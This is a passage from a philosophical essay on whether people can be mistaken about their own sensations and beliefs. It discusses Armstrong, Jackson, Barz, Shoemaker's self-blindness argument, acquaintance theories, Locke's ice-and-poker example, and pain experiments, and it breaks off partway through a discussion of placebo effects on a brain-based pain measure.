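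In *Introspection*, Armstrong's example of an error is a frightened man who has "mis-introspected" his fear as anger. The man falsely believes that he is angry, and if he does not realise that he is afraid, his introspection is also incomplete.

This mistake is believable, and it might be detectable without a brain scan. If the man says he is furious with a barking dog but keeps backing away from it, his behaviour suggests fear. But Armstrong made the example up, so although it explains what an introspective error would be like on his theory, it is not evidence that anyone has made one.

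The example also does not show that the woman with toothache could be wrong about her pain. Fear and anger involve tendencies to act, such as wanting to run or to hit someone, and a person can easily be wrong about those. Jackson could accept the whole example and point out that his thesis concerns pains, itches and after-images. He might add that the frightened man is right about his pounding heart and knotted stomach, the parts of his condition that most resemble pain. To show that the woman could be wrong, Armstrong needed an argument that applied to any mental state.

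### Pain and the belief that one is in pain

His argument from distinct existences does apply to any mental state. It relies on a principle that Armstrong took from Hume. Applied to the woman's report, the 1963 version goes as follows:

1. The woman's awareness of her pain is distinct from the pain.
2. If two things are distinct, either could exist without the other (Hume's principle).
3. So her awareness could exist without the pain.
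4. If it did, she would be mistaken about her own present state.

Armstrong recognised that "awareness" is not quite the right word, because nobody can be aware of a pain that does not exist. We can follow Jackson and put the argument in terms of the person's *belief* that she is in pain.

Armstrong supported the first premise by arguing that the alternative is circular. If having a pain logically involved being aware of something, that something would have to be the pain itself, so we would have to mention pain to explain what pain is. He thought this was no better than defining a cat as something whose parents were cats. Jackson found the argument poor, since circularity is a fault in definitions and has nothing to do with whether a pain and the awareness of it are two things or one. But he agreed with the conclusion, because a pain can throb and be in the hand but can't be correct or incorrect,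 as a belief can.

Jackson objected to Hume's principle instead, and gave two counterexamples:

- **Husband and wife.** A husband is distinct from his wife, yet "I am a husband" entails "I have a wife".
- **Colour and extension.** An object's colour is distinct from its extension, meaning the space it takes up. Yet "A is coloured" entails "A is extended".

If he is right, two things can be distinct even though one guarantees the other, and the woman's belief might guarantee her pain in the same way. He also considered whether "distinct" might mean differing in meaning, as two statements can. This reading does not help Armstrong either, since "A is red" and "A is not green" differ in meaning and the first still entails the second.

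In the 1968 book Armstrong added that a scanning mechanism must be separate from what it scans. Jackson had already granted that the belief and the pain are two things, so this changed nothing for him. Even some philosophers who doubted infallibility admired Jackson's reply. Barz quotes Brian Ellis, who wrote in 1976 that he could not find any serious flaw in it.

Whether the two counterexamples to Hume's principle succeed depends largely on what "distinct" means, which *Introspection and Distinctness* describes as notoriously hard to pin down. Nearly fifty years after Jackson's paper, Barz argued that the right account of distinctness saves the principle from both.

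### Things themselves, under any description

Barz first reinterprets Hume's principle as a claim about things themselves, however we describe them. Philosophers call this a *de re* claim, as opposed to a *de dicto* claim, which is about whatever fits a description. On the *de re* reading, sunburn is not a counterexample, though it might also look like one because it is distinct from sunshine and there can't be sunburn without sunshine. That is only because we don't call a skin condition "sunburn" unless the sun caused it. The red, sore patch on my neck could have existed in a world without sunshine, although it would not then have been sunburn.

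He also argues that "distinct" has to mean more than "not identical". The set containing three particular coins is not identical to any of the coins, but that set could not exist without each of them. On his reading, two things are distinct only if they share no parts, constituents or members. The repaired argument is:

1. If two things share no parts, constituents or members, either could exist without the other.
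2. My belief that I am having a certain experience shares no parts, constituents or members with that experience.
3. So the belief could exist without the experience, and the experience without the belief.

Nobody could have been Queen Elizabeth II's husband if she had never existed. But Prince Philip, the man who was her husband, could have existed without her, as a bachelor or married to someone else. Barz concludes that the example doesn't contradict Hume's principle, because the principle is about Philip and not about whoever fits the description "Elizabeth's husband".

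Colour and extension are a harder case. Barz considers one object's exact shade of red and its exact surface area, and points out that the object could have had that shade with a different area, or that area with a different shade, so neither of these particular features requires the other. Nothing can be coloured without having *some* size, but that is a general claim, not one about two particular things.

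Jackson may have meant the general properties of being coloured and being extended. Barz replies to this reading that a property can exist without anything having it, as the property of being a winged horse does. If so, the fact that nothing could *have* colour without having size does not show that one property could not *exist* without the other. Armstrong denied that there are properties nothing ever has, so he could not have given this reply without changing that view.

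Barz also considers a counterexample based on Saul Kripke's view that nobody could have had different parents. If so, Elizabeth could not have existed without her father, George VI, although they share no parts. Barz rejects Kripke's view because it implies that Elizabeth could not have existed without certain primitive organisms at the beginning of evolution, which he finds close to absurd. This objection isn't very persuasive, since anyone who accepts the claim about parents will probably accept it about remote ancestors too.

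Perhaps a belief caused by a pain could not have existed without that pain. Armstrong could allow this exception, because it would protect only beliefs with that cause. Something else could still cause a belief that one is in pain, just as fear caused the man's belief that he was angry.

### From this pain to any pain

The repaired principle may be true and still not show that the woman's report could be false. Her report could be false only if her mental state could exist without the pain and still be the belief that she is in pain. Prince Philip could have existed without Elizabeth, but he would not have been her husband. A defender of infallibility could similarly say that the woman's state could exist without any pain, but would not then be a belief that she was in pain.

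Bruce Langtry made a related point before either Jackson or Barz. In *Perception and corrigibility*, Langtry (1970) was discussing whether a religious experience could guarantee the existence of God, and he objected to the argument from distinct existences on the ground that John's father could not exist without John. He expected the reply that the man could have existed childless and would then not have been John's father. He answered that a guarantee can depend on a description and still be a good one. For example, in 1970 Richard Nixon was President and therefore commander-in-chief of the armed forces. Nixon might never have become President, but if the President is awake, then the commander-in-chief is awake, and we can establish who is President by looking at the election, without first checking who commands the forces.

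Infallibility is a guarantee of this kind, because it concerns mental states *described as* beliefs that one is in pain. David Lewis, whose materialism was close to Armstrong's, showed in 1972 how a materialist could accept infallibility. As Barz explains in a note, Lewis allowed that the brain state that normally counts as the belief might occur without the one that normally counts as the pain, but then the first state would not count as a belief that one is in pain.

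Lewis's proposal is consistent, but it makes beliefs about pain very unlike other beliefs. If I believe that it is raining after the rain has stopped, my belief is false, but it is still a belief that it is raining. We would need a reason to think that a belief about pain stops being one when there is no pain. The best argument for infallibility would be that beliefs about pain are special in this way, but the proposal shows only that a materialist could say so.

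Barz's treatment of colour has a similar gap. He shows that an exact shade can exist without a particular area, but not that it can exist without any area. Applied to pain, his argument would show that the woman's belief could exist without this particular toothache. Infallibility allows that, so long as she has some pain whenever she has the belief. Armstrong needs it to be possible for her to have the belief with no pain at all.

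Armstrong considered colour and extension himself. According to H. D. Lewis's account in *Some Recent Objections to Dualism*, he said that anyone who thinks a pain and the awareness of it cannot exist separately must identify a logical connection between them like the one between colour and extension, and he could find none. I can't imagine a colour that doesn't cover anything, so that connection is fairly easy to see. It is much harder to see what would connect a belief about pain with some pain or other. Perhaps the argument from distinct existences works best as a demand for an explanation. If two things share no parts, we should assume that either can exist without the other until someone explains why not.

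### A difficulty for Armstrong's own view of pain

Armstrong thought that what makes something a mental state of a certain kind is what it tends to cause. In *Introspection* he describes a mental state as a state of the person "apt for the bringing about of certain bodily behaviour". Barz works with a fuller definition, on which pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically causes:

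- pain behaviour, such as wincing
- a desire for the pain to stop
- the belief that one is in pain

Suppose that the state that does all this is the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres. By Hume's principle, C-fibres could fire without producing the belief. But if a state has to cause the belief to count as pain, the firing would not be pain on that occasion, so we would not have found a case of pain without the belief. This is the same kind of problem as the one about Prince Philip. We cannot separate the state from the belief if we think of it *as pain*, and if we think of it apart from any description, "we lose sight of the pain", as Barz puts it.

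Barz sees two ways out. One is to leave the belief out of the definition of pain, but he worries that this would beg the question against philosophers who think that being in pain involves believing that one is. He prefers the second, which is to stop defining pain by its causes and effects. On this view, the word "pain" refers to a particular feeling in every possible situation, whatever that feeling causes. We can then imagine the feeling without the belief. He points out that a materialist can still accept this, because the feeling may itself be a brain state. But Armstrong would have to give up his account of what mental states are.

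It isn't clear that Armstrong would have to accept this consequence. Barz admits that the definition he uses is closer to David Lewis's than to Armstrong's, which mentions only behaviour. Barz's definition also requires only that pain typically cause the belief that one is in pain. A state could fail to cause that belief on one occasion and still be pain, just as a tablet that fails to relieve a headache is still aspirin. The definition rules out only a kind of pain that does not even tend to produce the belief. Infallibility and self-intimation are supposed to hold without exception, so a single exception would refute either.

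The difficulty also concerns pain without the belief, which would be an omission. The woman's report would be false if she had the belief without the pain. That case would raise a corresponding difficulty only if we defined the belief by its cause, as we define sunburn, so that a belief had to be caused by pain to count as a belief that one is in pain. If we say only that pain *typically* causes the belief, something else can sometimes cause it.

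### What the surviving argument proves

A critic of the repaired argument can still deny its second premise, that the belief and the experience share no parts. Barz doesn't defend this premise, because Jackson had accepted it. H. D. Lewis thought Armstrong's root mistake was to treat a pain and the awareness of it as distinct existences. In *Some Recent Objections to Dualism*, he grants that the woman may be wrong to call her pain toothache, throbbing, or the worst she has ever had. But he thinks she cannot have the pain without being aware of what it is essentially like.

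Lewis challenges Armstrong to say what *observations* make him so certain of his own pain, since nobody works out that he is in pain from his own screams. Armstrong would agree that nobody does. But he modelled introspection on bodily sense, which also needs no such evidence and can still be wrong. The woman needs no evidence that she is in pain, but it doesn't follow that she can't be wrong about it.

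The acquaintance approach, which Gertler (2012) defends in *Renewed Acquaintance*, denies the premise more precisely. Barz lists her among several philosophers who hold that, for some beliefs about experience, the experience is part of the belief. A belief that contains a pain could not exist without that pain. This would rule out error only for beliefs of that sort, and the woman might also have an ordinary belief that she is in pain, such as one her dentist could share. Sydney Shoemaker and others have a different reason for denying that the mental state and the belief are separate. They hold that a rational person who is in the state already counts as believing that she is.

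So Jackson was right about most of the arguments. The two that rely on time and memory fail, and so does the slogan about being right and wrong. Brain science might reveal errors if they are possible, but it cannot prove that errors are possible. Jackson's counterexamples do not refute the argument from distinct existences, which gives us good reason to think that the woman could be wrong. That argument is not a proof, because someone may yet explain why a belief about pain cannot exist without pain.

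Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show how often people are wrong about their pains. It applies to every report of pain, including the true ones, and would be just as sound if nobody had ever made a mistake. Armstrong never claimed that such mistakes were common. To find out whether people actually make mistakes about their sensations, we have to look at particular cases, such as a blindfolded man who expects a red-hot poker but is touched with ice.

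## The person who cannot introspect: Shoemaker's defence of built-in self-knowledge

One could answer Armstrong's argument from distinct existences by explaining why a mental state and a belief about it must go together. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought he could explain this. He argues that no one could be *self-blind*, his term for a person who is as intelligent and rational as the rest of us, and who understands what beliefs and pains are, but who has no introspective access to her own. A self-blind person could still learn about her mind as other people would, by watching what she does or looking at a scan of her brain.

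If introspection is inner sense, a self-blind person could exist. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, point out that blind people are as rational as anyone else and lack only a mechanism for detecting things around them. If we detect our own mental states with another such mechanism, someone could lack that one and still reason perfectly well. So if self-blindness is impossible, that counts against Armstrong's model.

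A self-blind person has no introspective access at all, so someone who only occasionally fails to notice a mental state is not self-blind. Shoemaker accepts that a wounded soldier may not notice his pain until the battle is over. In *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, which first appeared in 1994, Shoemaker (2010) rejects both the Cartesian picture of a mind transparent to itself and the opposite picture. Stoljar states Shoemaker's thesis as a weakened form of self-intimation, on which, necessarily, if you are in a mental state, you are rational, and certain background conditions hold, you will believe that you are in it. The conditions are that you can form the belief, that being in the state matters to you at the time, and that you have no evidence against it, such as a doctor's word.

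Stoljar compares extreme pain with extreme debt. A rational man on his way to see his accountant may have no idea that he is ruined, although he understands debt and cares deeply about it. It is much harder to imagine him unaware that he is in extreme pain. The driver who comes to is not a clear counterexample, because his own seeing may not have mattered to him while he drove. But the conditions also make the thesis hard to test, since a defender can often explain a failure of self-knowledge by saying that one of them was not met.

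### Armstrong's telepath

Shoemaker had given a shorter argument against inner sense in 1963. I can see Jones, see a tree, and see whether Jones sees the tree. If introspection were like this, I should be able to perceive myself, perceive one of my mental states, and perceive that I am not aware of that state. But in perceiving the state I would be aware of it, so Shoemaker concluded that the comparison with perception fails.

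In *Introspection*, Armstrong calls this argument ingenious but unconvincing. It reminds him of George Berkeley's argument that nothing can exist unthought of, because we think of a thing whenever we try to imagine it existing unthought of. He first changes the example to one about someone else's mind. Suppose I learn by telepathy that Jones is angry and then, after concentrating harder, learn in the same way that he is unaware of it. I have inferred nothing from his behaviour, and there seems to be no contradiction in what I have learned.

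Armstrong then turns to his own mind. He imagines receiving unwelcome news, examining himself to see whether he has really accepted it, and realising that part of his mind has not. (He might notice that he keeps acting as if the news were false.) Armstrong says that one part of his mind then perceives that another part fails to perceive the truth. Shoemaker could object that if part of Armstrong's mind perceives the truth, Armstrong perceives it. Armstrong agrees, but says that he also fails to perceive it.

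The telepathy example is more convincing than the divided-mind example, which requires us to say that the same person both does and doesn't perceive something. Armstrong didn't need either example, because the same oddity occurs in ordinary vision. I can't look at a tree and see that I am not seeing it, and nobody concludes from this that vision isn't perception.

### George and the rain

The argument from self-blindness, which Shoemaker published in 1988, is harder to answer. It uses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining but I don't believe it" is an absurd thing to assert, although it could easily be true, since it often rains without my knowing. Shoemaker imagines a self-blind man called George. In outline, following Byrne and Paul, the argument is:

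1. George is rational and understands belief, so he will see that "It is raining but I don't believe it" is improper and will avoid saying it.
2. He will also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
3. If we continue in this way, nothing he says or does will give away his lack of ordinary self-knowledge.
4. But then we could not be sure that self-blindness is not the normal human condition.
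5. It is better to conclude that nobody could be self-blind about their beliefs.

George can do more than avoid one odd sentence. Parrott (2017) explains in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that if George has lost his keys and has only a hunch about where they are, he can say "I believe they're in my office" to make a guarded claim. He will also have practical reasons to talk about his beliefs. Winokur (2022) quotes Shoemaker on how people who work together need to communicate to pursue a shared goal efficiently.

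Step 3 is doubtful, though, because George's evidence about the weather may conflict with his evidence about himself. In Byrne and Paul's example, the cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George observes that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. He has good evidence both that it is raining and that he does not believe it. He knows he should not say so, but he will be puzzled in a way a normal person would not be.

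Shoemaker had considered this kind of objection and replied that George's evidence about himself should include the fact that he has good evidence of rain. If a man has seen the wet cat and heard the forecast, his leaving without an umbrella suggests that he couldn't find it, not that he thinks the day is dry. Byrne and Paul answer that having this evidence involves believing that the cat is wet and that the forecast is for rain. George can include it among the facts about himself only if he already knows what he believes, which is what he is supposed to lack. He might work some of it out as an onlooker would, by remembering that he was facing the cat when it came in. But he would have to do this repeatedly, and it is hard to believe that he would never make a mistake.

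Even if he never does, it doesn't follow that he has ordinary self-knowledge, and Byrne and Paul ask why Shoemaker hasn't just described a good way of faking it. Parrott thinks this misses Shoemaker's point, because George isn't imitating anyone. Because George is rational, he reasons from what he takes to be true to what he should say and do, and this leads him to say he believes things when he does believe them.

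Even if George knows his own beliefs, he may not know them by introspection. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. She thinks the third-person evidence available to George can explain why he behaves as he does with Moore's sentence. If she is right, George can know what he believes and still be self-blind, because Shoemaker's definition allows a self-blind person to learn about his own mind in the way others do.

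George's success also wouldn't show that the rest of us lack an inner sense. Byrne and Paul compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues so well that most don't know they are colour-blind until someone tests them, and whose condition was discovered only in 1798. Nobody concludes from this that normal colour vision doesn't exist. Similarly, rational people might have an inner sense and be able to fall back on George's reasoning if that sense failed.

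Shoemaker also relies on our finding step 4 absurd, but some researchers accept something close to it. According to *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’*, Alison Gopnik and Peter Carruthers have proposed that people cannot introspect their beliefs and other attitudes, and instead infer them much as they infer other people's. The paper argues against this view. But evidence about how human minds work could bear on the dispute, so Shoemaker cannot treat the possibility as a contradiction.

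### Beliefs that contain beliefs

Shoemaker's positive view is *constitutive*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* explains that, on this view, if you are rational and have the relevant concepts, believing something constitutes believing that you believe it. No inner detector has to produce the second belief from the first. Other philosophers reverse the relation and say that taking yourself to believe something can make it true that you do.

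This gives Shoemaker a version of infallibility about belief as well as of self-intimation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes (2015) on his 2009 paper, he holds that the belief that you believe something contains the belief it is about as a part and can't exist without it. So nobody can falsely believe that she believes something. Shoemaker says that anyone who seems to do so really has contradictory beliefs.

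Suppose a woman sincerely says she believes her neighbourhood is safe but, like someone in an example of Parrott's, keeps checking the locks, walks home very fast and glances over her shoulder. Armstrong could say she is wrong about what she believes, while Shoemaker would say she believes the neighbourhood is safe and also believes it isn't. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so it cannot refute Shoemaker's claim that such errors are impossible. But even on his description, she has failed to notice one of her beliefs, and someone who relied on her report to predict what she would do after dark would often be wrong.

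Parrott notes that people usually answer "Do you believe that it is raining?" as George does, by thinking about the weather. This method often works well, but the woman's case suggests how it can fail. If she considers the crime figures and concludes that the area is safe, she learns what she now judges to be true, but not whether she also has a fear-driven belief that it is unsafe.

### "His pains hurt, but they don't hurt him"

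A person cannot find out whether he has toothache by thinking about the weather, so Shoemaker needs a different argument for pain, based on what pain makes people want and do. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) divides this argument into two cases, one in which a self-blind person finds her pains unpleasant and one in which she does not.

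- **She finds them unpleasant but is unaware of this.** She might go to the cupboard for aspirin but could not explain why. Shoemaker doubts that she would then count as an agent acting on her dislike of the pain.
- **The pains are unpleasant, but she does not find them so.** In Shoemaker's words about a man in this condition, "His pains hurt, but they don't hurt him." If this were possible, some of our innocent pastimes might be extremely unpleasant without our ever noticing.
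- **The pains are not unpleasant at all.** Shoemaker does not discuss this possibility, but presumably he would say that they are not pains.

The second possibility seems absurd, and the third would at least not be pain as we know it. The first is much easier to defend. A self-blind woman could notice that she was holding her jaw and wincing, conclude that she had toothache, and use this to explain her trip to the cupboard. Her life would be strange, because she might be halfway across the room before she knew what she was doing. But Shoemaker's definition allows this sort of self-knowledge, so he needs to show that her life is impossible, not just strange.

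According to the guide, one point in his favour is that someone who finds her pain unpleasant is not blind to the pain itself, only to certain facts about it. This is plausible, since a dog can want a pain to stop without having any beliefs about its own mind. But if a pain can distress someone who does not believe that she is in pain, that is still a problem for self-intimation.

Shoemaker extends the argument to visual experience, where it is weaker. If a self-blind woman looks at a white wall under red light without knowing what the lighting is, she can't tell what colour the wall is, and neither could anyone else. But she also can't say how it *looks* to her, which other people could. The University of Notre Dame's guide points out that this would make her condition detectable, not impossible. The example also fits poorly with the argument about George. Parrott quotes Shoemaker as saying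 that if self-blindness about belief were possible, there should be something that would show it. In the wall case, the woman's inability to say how the wall looks to her would show her self-blindness.

### Does rationality explain the connection?

Parrott accepts, for the sake of argument, that self-blindness about belief is impossible, but he denies that a belief and the belief that one has it must therefore overlap. Shoemaker compares beliefs with trees, which can exist without anyone to perceive them because they are independent of perception. But a belief is a feature of a person, and two features may be distinct even though a certain *kind* of person cannot have one without the other. The guide illustrates this with lifespans. A human who is short-lived by our standards necessarily lives for less than 120 years. This is true because of what "short-lived" means, and we learn nothing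 from it about what it is to be human. Likewise, Shoemaker specified that the self-blind person is rational, and perhaps she is impossible because of her rationality.

Parrott argues that a rational person needs a way of knowing her beliefs that does not go through her behaviour. If I discover that I think my neighbourhood is unsafe by noticing that I check the locks, I have evidence about myself but none about the neighbourhood. For all I can tell from this, I may have no good reason for my belief. But a rational person takes her beliefs to depend on reasons, and she gives up a belief if she decides there are none for it.

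Parrott's account fits the evidence of ordinary life better than Shoemaker's. Because it keeps a belief distinct from the knowledge of it, a person could have the general capacity for self-knowledge and still be mistaken about particular beliefs or fail to notice them, which Parrott counts as an advantage. It also means that Shoemaker could be right about George without showing that self-knowledge is infallible.

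Shoemaker has another argument that rational people must know what they believe: they have to find and correct contradictions among their beliefs. Stoljar reports Richard Moran's reply that this can happen without the person's involvement. Shoemaker answered that people sometimes correct their beliefs deliberately, by collecting data or doing an experiment. Stoljar sides with Moran, because the brain could drop a belief when it meets contrary evidence without first forming a belief about that belief.

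Stoljar notices that Armstrong is in a similar position. Armstrong held that purposeful thinking requires introspection, and such thinking looks very much like what Shoemaker calls rationality. So Armstrong seems committed to saying that a rational thinker could not be self-blind about the purposes that guide her thinking. By Shoemaker's test, he would then not be an inner-sense theorist. He can avoid this by giving up the claim about purposeful thinking, which the example of mental arithmetic already made doubtful.

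### When the experience is part of the judgement

The acquaintance approach protects far fewer judgements from error than Shoemaker tried to, but does so more directly. Gertler asks the reader to pinch herself gently and attend to how it feels. She thinks the feeling can then supply part of the content of the reader's judgement about it. David Chalmers similarly holds that an experience helps to constitute the content of what he calls a *direct phenomenal belief*, so such a belief cannot be false.

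The idea descends from Bertrand Russell, who held that we are acquainted only with things whose existence we cannot doubt. I can doubt that there is a table in front of me because light and nerves stand between the table and my experience, and something may have gone wrong along the way. Gertler defends a more modest claim than Russell's, that *some* introspective knowledge consists of judgements that meet three conditions:

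- The judgement has a direct tie, not merely a causal one, to the experience that makes it true.
- Its justification depends only on the person's conscious states at that moment.
- It is more strongly justified than any judgement about contingent facts that fails the first two conditions.

The protected judgement is roughly "I feel *this*", made while attending to the feeling, with "this" referring to how it feels. "This is anger" is not protected, because it compares the feeling with other occasions of anger and may imply something about what the person is inclined to do. Nor is "This is the same ache as yesterday", which depends on memory. "I am in pain" is protected if the painful feeling itself supplies what the speaker means by "pain", but not if she is using the general concept she shares with other people. "I am not in pain" has no protection of this kind, because there is no pain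 for the judgement to contain.

The protection doesn't extend to how we classify our experiences, as an example from Bogardus shows. He is in a paint store, looking at a maroon sample that fills the centre of his visual field, and he believes that he is having an experience of scarlet. He uses the example against the whole idea that introspective beliefs contain the experiences they are about. It does refute the claim that the belief "I am experiencing scarlet" can't be false. But a more careful defender of the idea can say that he was right that the colour looked like *this* to him and wrong only to classify it as scarlet.

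A judgement that cannot be false may still not be knowledge. Bogardus asks us to suppose that the number of hairs on your head is even in the actual world. Then the claim that it is even *in the actual world* could not have been false, so nobody could believe it falsely. But if you only guessed it, you would have no grounds for being sure. Gertler agrees that a direct tie to the experience guarantees only truth, and she uses her second and third conditions to deal with justification.

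Armstrong argues against acquaintance from his own account of mental states. In *Introspection*, he compares awareness of our minds with feeling an unidentified object press against the skin, when we learn only that something is pressing on us and how hard. In the same way, he thinks, we learn through introspection only that we are in some state that tends to produce certain behaviour. He finds it hard to see how direct contact with a state could reveal so little about it. Gertler's pinch example suggests an obvious reply. When I attend to the feeling, I seem to learn more than that something in me tends to make me pull my arm away. Armstrong's argument will therefore convince mainly people who already accept his account of the mind.

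Both sides agree that "this is anger" can be false. "I feel this" is of little use to anyone else. A doctor wants to know whether the pain is burning or throbbing and whether it is worse than last week, and to answer, the patient has to classify and compare. Gertler claims only that some judgements, possibly very few, meet her conditions, so no example of a mistaken report can refute her. For the same reason, the doctor can't use Gertler's approach to determine whether this particular patient's description is right.

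### From "I am not in pain" to the soul

Bogardus wants certainty about a judgement that acquaintance leaves out, "I am not in fierce pain right now". By "certain" he means that no further evidence ought to make him any less confident. He extends Baier's argument that materialism makes introspection fallible as follows:

1. If I am a thing with parts, such as a brain, I cannot be certain that introspection is not a causal process that takes time.
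2. If it is such a process, I could get good evidence that I am in fierce pain right now, although I seem not to be.
3. If I cannot be certain that something is false, I cannot be certain that its consequences are false.
4. So if I am a thing with parts, I cannot be certain that I could never get such evidence.

Because Bogardus trusts this certainty more than he trusts materialism, he concludes that he has no parts. The argument would work equally well against a soul with parts, so it challenges more than materialism.

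He chose a negative belief so that nobody could reply that the experience was part of it. One might appeal to self-intimation instead. If fierce pain always made me believe that I was in pain, I could infer that I was not in pain from my lack of that belief. Bogardus answers that I would first have to be certain that I lacked the belief, and a faulty process might mislead me about that too.

A similar difficulty affects Shoemaker's guarantee, which covers only rational people under suitable conditions. In a note, Bogardus points out that a clever surgeon could interfere with someone's brain so that those conditions no longer held. Shoemaker could reply that his thesis doesn't apply to such a patient. But then a person can't rely on the thesis for reassurance unless she already knows that nobody has interfered with her brain.

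A soul without parts might be no better off, since its introspection might also take time and go wrong. Bogardus replies that nothing in the idea of a simple soul forces us to take this possibility seriously, whereas the idea of a brain does. This advantage is small, because he has not explained how a soul could introspect without any risk of error, and he rules out a faulty process in the soul by appealing to the same certainty he used against the brain.

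The materialist's best answer is to accept the fourth step and give up that kind of certainty. If you were sitting comfortably while a surgeon showed you excellent evidence that you were in agony, it is hard to imagine believing the surgeon, but the materialist has to admit that in some possible case you should. She can add that the evidence would have to be extraordinary, and that the surgeon's methods would ultimately depend on other people's reports of pain. The materialist can therefore be about as confident as anyone ever is that she is not in fierce pain.

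She denies Bogardus's further claim that no possible evidence should lower that confidence. He may be able to tell by introspection that he feels no pain, but he has no special authority about what evidence could exist or how he ought to respond to it, because claims about those things are not reports of how he feels.

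## Ice taken for a red-hot poker: errors about a sensation

The philosopher Don Locke thought people could make ordinary mistakes about their sensations. In *Perception and Our Knowledge of the External World* (1967), he describes an initiation trick. A blindfolded man can hear and smell a poker heating up, and his initiators tell him they are about to brand him with it. Instead, they push a piece of ice into his bare stomach, and he screams. Locke thinks there is a reasonable case for saying the man mistakes a sensation of cold for one of heat. He will probably see through the trick almost at once. But if he died of fright before he did, Locke says, he would die thinking that he felt intense heat or pain when he did not.

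If Locke is right, infallibility fails even in the narrow form Jackson defends, which covers only simple sensations such as pains and itches. The case depends only on whether Locke has described the man correctly, not on any general principle about distinct existences.

### What the man might be getting wrong

There are at least three ways to describe what happens when the ice touches him:

- *Misjudgement*: he feels cold and believes that he feels heat.
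- *Felt heat*: because he expects heat, he really does feel heat for a moment. He is right about his sensation and wrong about what is touching him.
- *No judgement*: he feels cold and believes that a red-hot poker is touching him, but he has no belief at all about his sensation.

Only misjudgement is an introspective error. In the other two cases, the man makes a mistake about the world that anyone could make if blindfolded and lied to.

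Jackson points out that the man might really feel heat. Cold things such as dry ice can cause burning sensations, and with enough theatrical preparation an ordinary block of ice might briefly do the same. But he admits that this need not happen, so he assumes for the sake of argument that the man feels only cold. He then defends infallibility by arguing that the man makes no judgement about his sensation.

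Jackson's reason is that people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can believe that a theatre has 391 seats without believing that the number of seats is 17 times 23. The man believes that a red-hot poker is touching him and that red-hot pokers cause intense, painful heat. It follows from these beliefs that he is feeling intense, painful heat, but Jackson says the man need not have drawn that conclusion. Just before the touch, he believed he was *about* to feel heat, but that was a prediction, and infallibility doesn't cover predictions.

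This is believable for the first fraction of a second. A terrified man is probably thinking about the poker, not the quality of his sensations, and he can scream without believing anything about them.

Even if the man shouts "It burns!", Jackson could say that "it" is the poker, and that the man is telling us what the poker is doing to his skin. But if someone immediately asks the man what he *feels*, and he sincerely answers, "Burning heat, on my stomach," he now has a belief about his sensation. To defend that belief as true, Jackson would have to say that the man does feel heat, but Jackson has already admitted that he need not feel any.

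A defender of infallibility might reply that the man isn't introspecting, because he inferred his answer from what he believes about the poker. This reply works for a version of infallibility that covers only introspective beliefs. It doesn't help Jackson, whose thesis isn't restricted to introspective beliefs and would also be refuted by a false belief that the man inferred.

Locke has a problem here too, because by the time the man replies, he may have realised that he is touching ice. If he then says "It was cold all along, I only thought it was hot", that is some evidence that he misjudged the sensation. But knowing about the ice could change his memory of the sensation as easily as the story about the poker changed the sensation itself.

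Some defenders of introspection think examples like this are easy to deal with. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* discusses the philosopher Patricia Churchland's list of alleged errors, which includes confusing heat with cold. The paper considers it plausible that in every case on the list, either introspection is accurate about simple qualities, such as colours, or the error concerns a complex attitude, such as mixed romantic feelings. A sensation of heat isn't a complex attitude, so the man would have to be right about how the ice feels. That may be so, but we would need evidence for it.

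### A very cold rod

Psychologists have come fairly close to staging Locke's trick. Moseley and Arntz (2007), in *The context of a noxious stimulus affects the pain it evokes*, touched people's hands for half a second with a rod at −20°C. With each touch they showed either a red cue, which meant "hot", or a blue one, which meant "cold". People rated the rod as hot with the red cue and cold with the blue one, about 5.5 points apart on an 11-point scale. The red cue also raised their ratings of the pain's intensity by about 3 points and its unpleasantness by about 3.5.

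Moseley and Arntz concluded that the meaning of a stimulus affects the *experience* it causes, which is the felt-heat description. But people would give the same ratings if they misjudged a cold sensation, or if they were thinking about the rod rather than their sensations.

An earlier experiment shows that the ratings can be interpreted in more than one way. In *The meaning of pain influences its experienced intensity* (2004), 31 students had a very cold metal bar placed against their necks after the experimenter had suggested that it was either hot or cold. They rated the bar as hotter when they thought it was hot. The researchers used these ratings to check that the students had believed the suggestion, whereas in the later experiment much the same answer is treated as evidence of what people felt.

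One of Moseley and Arntz's results is slight evidence that people felt heat. With the red cue, people rated the rod about 2 points hotter when they were looking at it than when they were looking away. The cue gave them the same information either way, so they weren't just reporting what it told them. But looking at the rod may only have made them more confident that it was hot.

### Building a brain measure of pain

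To choose between felt heat and misjudgement, we need evidence about the sensation that doesn't come from what the person says. Armstrong hoped that brain science would supply it. The closest thing in this research is a measure of pain, not of heat and cold. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, describe how they built what researchers now call the Neurologic Pain Signature:

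1. They scanned the brains of 20 healthy people while applying heat to their left forearms. They chose four temperatures for each person on the basis of that person's own ratings, from a harmless warmth averaging 41°C to strong pain at about 47°C.
2. They used machine learning to give each of many tiny regions of the brain a weight, so that the weighted activity predicted how much pain people reported.
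3. To score a new scan, they multiply the activity in each region by its weight and add up the results. A higher total means more predicted pain.

They tested the method by predicting each person's ratings from a signature built from everyone else's data. The predictions were off by about one point on a nine-point scale. In 33 new people, the signature had 93% sensitivity and specificity in distinguishing heat that the participants called painful from heat that they did not. It hardly responded when people who had recently had a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partners. Remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, cut the signature's response to painful heat by 53%, whether people knew they were getting the drug or thought they were getting nothing.

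### When a placebo lowers the rating but not the signature

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a cream that the experimenter calls a painkiller. Like the story about the poker, it changes what people expect to feel. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, pooled data from 603 healthy people in 20 brain-imaging studies. Each study compared responses to equally strong painful stimuli with and without a placebo.

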